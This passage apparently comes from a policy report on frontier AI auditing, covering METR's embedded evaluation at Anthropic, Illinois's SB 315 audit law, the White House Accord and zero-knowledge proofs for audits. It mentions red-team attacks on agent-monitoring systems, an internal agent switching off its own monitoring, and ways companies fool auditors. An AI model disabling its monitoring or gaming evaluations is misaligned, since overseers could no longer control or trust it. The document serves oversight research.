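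Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR has substantial funding of its own, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic, have also provided it with access to models and with tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model. METR may therefore depend on Anthropic less for money than for access, which it needs for much of its work.

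Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

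Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's because Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could harm that business. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

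### What METR found before it moved in

METR had been examining Anthropic's work for a year by then. Its public list includes:

| Date | Work on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Review of a trial report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage |
| March 12, 2026 | Review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March 26, 2026 | Three weeks of attacks on some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company |
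| May 8, 2026 | Review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research |
| September 22, 2026 | Summary of tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release |
| October 20, 2026 | Review of the August Risk Report's section on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| November 5, 2026 | Review of the August report's section on automated research, and a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |

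For the 2025 review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the March review, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of the report and judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In the attacks on the monitoring systems, METR's employee gathered a different kind of evidence by trying to defeat the safeguards, and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

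The May review shows why outsiders should check a company's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

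METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published reviews of both the original version and the planned revision. Publishing both prevents a company from looking better than it was by quietly correcting a draft after showing it to the reviewer.

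But the February report drew heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave this evidence out.

METR had also run a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside AI companies. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and surveyed 349 technical workers. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but, according to METR, had no editorial control. They redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

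### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The result was very different in November, when METR asked how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. This question is central to Amodei's essay because verifying a slowdown requires first measuring the speed of research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested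 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate about that estimate, but it suggested more confidence than the evidence supported. An auditor without the private report could not have known this.

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and time with its researchers. Most of the METR staff on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

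Part of the evidence was a composite score from many benchmarks, based on an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. In METR's main analysis, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

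In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the two figures do not necessarily conflict. If 55% of the time needed to improve a model was once the researchers' own work and 45% was waiting for training runs, making the researchers 12 times faster would cut the total time to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half. Even infinitely fast researchers would only raise the rate of progress to 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times the original rate.

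METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and state whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it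 might reach a different estimate.

### Between AAL-1 and AAL-2

METR calls these publications reviews and assessments. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, checking the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" is verification, while estimating the acceleration is evaluation. Neither compares the company with a full set of requirements, as a complete audit would.

The November assessment went further than AAL-1 in some ways. It covered the whole company's research, and METR saw models that the public did not know about. METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. An outsider who knows only release dates would miss a model that had been helping Anthropic's researchers for months.

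In other ways the audit fell short of AAL-2. METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR received more than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not confirm their scores by running the tests itself. The audit therefore does not fully meet two of the conditions for a verifiable claim, execution and identity. Its currency is also limited, because the estimate describes October 2026 and will soon be out of date if research is accelerating.

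The arrangement announced in October is closer to AAL-2. People who can use internal tools may find documents that nobody thought to give them, and they can compare what different teams say. But METR's access for the November assessment began two months before the announcement, so that assessment is weak evidence of what the six embedded staff can do. The arrangement does not reach AAL-3 or AAL-4, because Anthropic still provides the systems METR uses to examine the company. Three METR employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others, so the AAL scale is not a wholly independent standard for judging METR.

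The expectation that AAL-2 was achievable in the near term has therefore proved partly right, since within the year at least one leading company granted the kind of access AAL-2 requires. Achieving an AAL-2 audit with that access depends on whether METR can examine all the main risks and check the company's statements against evidence METR finds itself.

### Capture, redaction and too few experts

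Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk will befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. An evaluator who never meets the researchers may not know which documents matter. METR's record offers some reassurance, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned its wording in November. But METR did the May review and most of the November work before it had desks at the company. Capture would probably develop slowly, so a better test will be whether METR still publishes such criticism after a year or two inside the company.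 Rotating the staff would help, as would a waiting period before any of them could take a job at Anthropic.

More evidence supports the objection to redactions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up AI responsibly, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

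McCandlish's argument is reasonable up to a point. If the evidence contained a recipe for faster AI research, publishing it would speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and METR (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Even so, in August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

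But the argument applies most strongly to the claims that matter most here. The spring trial concerned whether AI agents could cause harm inside companies, and it needed few important redactions. In November the subject was the speed of research, and most of the best evidence was redacted. A future claim that Anthropic has slowed down would rest on the same kind of evidence, and the public would again have to take METR's word for much of it. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

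One remedy is for someone other than the company to see everything. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A second independent evaluator could also read the hidden evidence and say whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. With either measure, the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement, though the evidence would remain unpublished.

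The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. A team of six cannot cover every role at Anthropic. Irene Solaiman is policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. She has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture may help train more evaluators, but it would also make many of them financially dependent on the industry. If companies bar evaluators from working for two of them at the same time, each company will need its own team.

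All of these terms are voluntary, so Anthropic could narrow them if a finding became expensive to act on. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them.

### What companies do with the findings

Even a well-designed audit achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on what outsiders found. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. These contained 1,120 findings about frontier models.

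The researchers kept 211 negative findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of those, or 86%. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 findings had some effect on public policy, but only one case involved binding action.

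The 25 documented responses show that at least 14% of the findings led to action, but the true share could be far higher. Companies did not necessarily ignore the other 154 warnings (86%). A company may repair a fault without announcing it, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or it may have found the same fault earlier. The study gives good evidence only that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a finding.

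Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault, verifying the repair and following up. METR's staff at Anthropic could already do some of this. If they found that an internal agent could switch off its own monitoring, they could report it, wait for the repair and try the same attack again. They could then publish the date of the repair and whether the attack still worked, without explaining how to carry it out.

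## Audits required by law and by pledge: Illinois and the White House Accord

METR works inside Anthropic on terms that the company could change or withdraw. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether evaluations on Anthropic's terms will create meaningful oversight. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law to impose safety duties on these companies, after California's and New York's, and the first to require audits.

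### Which developers and risks the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) classifies developers by computing power and revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bank with the loan scorer would fall far below the computing threshold, so its revenue would not matter. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need an audit.

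The law covers only *catastrophic risks*, which are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The audit therefore does not cover discrimination in hiring.

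From January 1, 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list avoids a problem with New York City's hiring law, under which outsiders can't tell which employers need an audit.

### What the auditor examines

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company.

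The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the Act that contains this duty. That section also requires the developer to publish a report on each new model no later than its release and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them.

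The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must explain the auditor's methods, describe the information reviewed and disclose conflicts of interest, so that readers can judge the audit itself.

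The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make it hard for the auditor to keep the evidence behind a finding. The Act refers only to "materials", so a developer might argue that it does not have to let the auditor interview staff or test models.

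### Independence, publication and penalties

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

An auditor who owns shares in the developer clearly fails this test. It is less clear whether a firm fails if it earns ten times its audit fee by advising the same developer, because the Act does not define "financial interest". AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is stricter. It recommends that an evaluation organisation working inside an AI company have no other significant business with that company.

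Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Act does not entitle the two state offices to the full report, although a court might order the developer to produce it in a lawsuit. The public and the officials who enforce the law could therefore face the same difficulty as with METR's redacted November assessment.

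A developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publish a required document or follow the developer's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives injured people no right to sue. A $1 million penalty equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about ten and a half minutes for one that takes in $50 billion. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost either company more than the penalty.

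The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the 30-day publication period starts only when the developer receives the report.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least eight of ten test networks. Its newest model breaks into seven, and the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor can inspect the test records and confirm that the company followed its framework, but the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe to release. The next year, the company could raise the threshold to nine without anyone's approval, though it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

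The penalties may encourage vague frameworks. A company that promises to test every model for 200 hours breaks the law if it stops after 150, but an auditor will struggle to show that a company did too little if it promised only "appropriate testing".

There are good reasons to limit the audit to compliance, though. No accepted standard settles how much risk is acceptable, just as none settles what "appropriate" means in the EU's AI Act, so an auditor who judged whether the framework was adequate would be giving a personal opinion with legal consequences. A compliance audit has a clearer baseline, and because the framework is public, researchers and legislators can criticise its thresholds themselves.

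The Act addresses adequacy indirectly, by requiring the framework to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and uses outsiders to assess its risks and safeguards. Once good standards exist, a developer that ignores them will have to defend that choice in public. Until then, a developer could probably comply by describing a very modest approach.

### What outsiders can learn from published documents

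California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, impose many of the same duties as the Illinois law but do not require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this difference as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Under all three laws, developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and must report risk assessments and serious incidents to state officials (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

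A dispute about OpenAI shows how much outsiders can establish without an auditor. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Under the framework, the company assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then gives the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier determines the safeguards.

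On September 14, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview version of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies must follow the rules in their frameworks, though "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

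OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI called that policy the foundation of its approach to serious risks and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

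Anyone can compare the framework with OpenAI's published model reports and see that the tiers are missing. The documents do not show why. OpenAI may have assigned tiers and kept them private, treated its older ratings as equivalent, or never done the assessment. An auditor with the access that Illinois requires could ask for dated records of each decision and the names of the people who approved it. If the records existed before the release, the remaining dispute would be about publishing the tiers. If there were none, OpenAI would have to explain how a policy without a rating for loss of control could satisfy a framework that requires one.

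OpenAI released these three models within about three months. Even with an annual audit, all of them could be in use for a long time before anyone checked the records.

### What six companies promised the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

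1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

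The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

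The Accord contained no dates. On December 3, the White House published a set of deadlines that the companies had agreed with a government task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
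| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit.

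The deadlines are also out of order, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards to audit against are due. Those standards are internal, so they could differ across the six companies. An auditor who found that all six had met their own standards would have shown little about which company was safer.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report on them. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may do this work could bring it more business. But the criticism is sound, and it is consistent with much of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

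The third layer is looser still because it allows an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluation need not check the company against any requirement. In Mascellino's account, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. A voluntary pledge is unlikely to count as a substitute for a developer's duties under the Illinois law. Illinois accepts compliance with a suitable federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

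### Who would write the criteria and approve the auditors

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, a similar phrase refers to detailed rules that accountants have developed over decades. An AI auditor could use ISAE 3000, the general standard that BSI's draft framework draws on. It covers how to gather evidence and report a conclusion, but not which safeguards a frontier model needs.

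California is trying to fill this gap. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new laws there. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's law HB 797 instructs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, advised legislators on some of these measures.

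Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but has no register of auditors. California is creating a register without requiring those audits, so an auditor who examines a Californian company under the Illinois law may have to register in California.

Registration alone is weak evidence of competence, because it may show only that an auditor has filled in a form. Accreditation is stronger evidence, because an outside body examines the auditor's staff, methods and independence before approving the auditor, much as EU member states assess the organisations they designate for conformity assessments. The most revealing check is to reopen a finished audit and see whether the evidence supports its conclusion, but neither system necessarily includes this.

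### What financial auditing learned about payment

Public companies in the United States choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. This arrangement failed most famously at Enron, an energy company that hid large debts and collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and about $27 million for other services.

The Transparency Coalition argues that firms risk their reputation when they approve a company's accounts, and cites Andersen's collapse as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen had a strong reputation to lose and still approved Enron's accounts. One likely reason is that the partners who worked with Enron depended on its fees much more than the firm as a whole did.

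Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves, with firms reviewing one another's work. That year, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and puts independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors of public companies, sets standards for their work and can fine or ban them. The board reviews a selection of their audits every year at the largest firms and at least every three years at most others, but no comparable body inspects AI audits.

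Under these reforms, the audited company still paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a more radical change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

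The experiment is good evidence that how auditors are paid and selected affects what they report, although the researchers changed several things at once. The result may apply less well to frontier AI, where few organisations have the necessary skills and findings are harder to check than pollution readings. But Illinois could try a similar system with few administrative changes. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

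### Auditor shopping and liability

*Auditor shopping* means looking for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. If each of five firms independently had a 30% chance of accepting a weak interpretation of a company's framework, the company would have an 83% chance of finding one that did. In finance, a public company that changes auditors must announce the change promptly and disclose recent disagreements over its accounts. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's explanation.

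The Illinois Act has no such rule. A developer could dismiss an auditor who was about to report a serious failure, then hire another. Because the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report, the public might never hear of the first audit. Some employers in New York City similarly paid for bias audits and then kept them private.

The Illinois Act sets penalties for developers but not for auditors. An auditor who signed a careless report might still be sued under other laws or lose customers. By contrast, American investors can sue a financial auditor over false statements in the accounts it certified for a sale of shares, and the auditor may have to show that it investigated properly.

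Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but too much could lead firms to refuse the work or limit their conclusions to statements nobody could dispute. Liability would also compensate few victims of the disasters the Act addresses, since damage of more than $1 billion would bankrupt most evaluation organisations. A more practical rule might punish auditors who ignore evidence or conceal a conflict of interest, while protecting those who follow a recognised method and turn out to be wrong.

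### Private auditors, government evaluators or both

The argument for private auditors is mostly about capacity. They can hire specialists quickly, and their staff can spend months inside a company. Several organisations can examine the same company and disagree in public, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. However, private auditors depend on the companies for payment or access.

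Government evaluators don't need the company's fees, and they can compare a model's abilities with classified information about weapons and foreign cyberattacks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Such a review can find a dangerous ability before customers get the model, whereas the Illinois audit may come months afterwards. But evaluators will learn little in 30 days about whether the company follows its own framework throughout the year.

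Public bodies also have weaknesses. A government may want a domestic company to succeed or may keep an embarrassing result secret. De Mooy calls the new framework "secretive". Officials can also miss violations, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed.

In finance, private firms do the audits, and a public body sets the rules and inspects the firms' work. A similar system for frontier AI could have private auditors examine each company's compliance, government specialists test the risks that involve classified information, and a public inspector with the right to see everything reopen some of the audits. This would address the main weaknesses of Illinois's law and the Accord better than either private or government auditors could alone. But it would be slow to build, because the inspector would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers and their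 auditors.

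## Proving an audit result without revealing the model: zero-knowledge proofs

A company can deceive even an independent, well-paid auditor by giving different answers during the audit from the ones it gives customers. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case. Japanese regulators used Meta's searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms to look for scams. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the regulators' search terms, repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. This was cheaper than checking every advertiser, and it made scam ads seem rarer than they were.

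### How few answers a company has to change

The bank would not need a second scorer to cheat in this way. It could simply overrule some of the scorer's answers to the auditor. Suppose the approval rates of two groups in the test data differ by *d*, the limit is ε, and the smaller group has *n* people. Changing one answer moves the difference by at most 1/n, so the bank must change at least this many:

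(|d| − ε) × n

If the scorer approves 60% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 women, and the limit on the gap is two percentage points, the bank can pass by approving 80 more women, which changes 4% of its answers. In a test of 200 men and 200 women, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of the gap.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only the company's audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness limit, so the auditor needs something to compare them with. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers an auditor who knows what type of model the company uses. An audit counts as manipulation-proof if all models of that type that fit the answers have nearly the same fairness measure.

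The auditor can also compare the model's answers with cases whose correct answers it already knows. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this fails if the company knows those cases and their correct answers too, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. If the cases are private, the auditor can suspect manipulation when the model gives more wrong answers than a good, honest model would.

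The researchers tested this on American employment data and photographs of celebrities. They used ordinary techniques for making models fairer to change only the answers given to the auditor. Without a check on wrong answers, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. With the check, the difference it could hide fell towards zero when the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling. In the other tasks, it could still hide some unfairness when the auditor had 5,000 cases. Good models usually give the same answer about whether someone is smiling, so false answers are easy to spot. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so an auditor would struggle to tell a bank's false answers from its model's genuine errors.

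Godinot and colleagues hide the test instead. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company fixes its answers to all of them. The auditor then reads the answers to a random sample through *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. Each lookup is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds in a database of one gigabyte. The auditor also includes some "canaries", cases for which they already have the system's real answer, perhaps from its public service. If the company changes *m* of *N* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and each has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company is:

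1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k

The researchers calculated this chance for a company that wants to hide half of its unfairness. On data about American criminal defendants, with 50 canaries, the chance rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% with the hidden sample. On a hate-speech dataset with a small initial difference and a small minority group, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The improvement depends on the company being cautious. In the calculation for the criminal data, the company changes 156 of 2,778 answers. This removes the whole difference between racial groups, so the company is likely to pass whichever sample the auditor draws. If it changed only 78 answers, it would pass about half the time. The share of false answers would then be the same as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would be no more likely to expose the company.

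### Commit, choose the test, prove

These methods look for signs of lying. Cryptography allows a more direct approach, in which the bank has to prove that its result came from one particular model:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the scorer's weights.
2. The auditor draws the test data at random and sends them to the bank.
3. The bank runs the scorer on the data, calculates the metric, and generates a proof that the committed weights give this result.
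4. The auditor, or anyone else with the test data, checks the proof against the commitment.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It is *hiding*, because nobody can work out the weights from it, and *binding*, because the bank cannot later open it to show different weights. The bank computes it from the weights *W* and a secret random number *r*, which prevents outsiders from guessing the weights and confirming the guess. If *c* is the commitment, *D* the test data, *m* the metric and τ the limit, the bank proves this statement:

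There are weights W and a number r such that c = Commit(W; r) and m(W, D) ≥ τ.

Everyone can see *c*, *D*, τ and the definition of *m*, while *W* and *r* stay secret. The metric might be accuracy. If the requirement limits the difference in approval rates to two percentage points, the metric could be one minus that difference, with τ = 0.98.

A zero-knowledge proof of this statement has three properties. *Completeness* means an honest bank whose scorer passes can produce a valid proof. *Soundness* means a bank without such weights has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. *Zero knowledge* means the proof reveals nothing about the secrets except that the statement is true. Many systems also produce short proofs that take far less work to check than to make.

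A short proof can cover a long calculation because two different polynomials rarely have the same value at a random point. The bank's software writes every intermediate result into a table and encodes the table as polynomials, which satisfy certain equations only if every step is correct. The checker tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so with about 10^76 points to choose from, a false calculation has roughly a 1 in 10^70 chance of passing. In practice, software derives the random point from the bank's own commitments, so the bank can make the proof alone and others can check it years later.

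South, Camuto and colleagues built a system of this kind for many types of model and examined what it reveals in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The weights stay secret, but outsiders can tell what kind of network it is. If the bank publishes a separate proof for each test application, outsiders also see every answer, and a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation. A further proof can combine the results and reveal only the metric, but this takes more computing, and somebody has to check the code that combines the results.

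### Why the commitment must come first

If the bank sees the test data before it commits, it can build a scorer that fits those data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead an auditor. In its main example, an insurer saves money by refusing claims. The insurer obtains the audit cases in advance and adds them to its training data with the correct answers, along with slightly altered copies of each case labelled "refuse". A model trained on these data answers the audit cases correctly and refuses almost everyone else.

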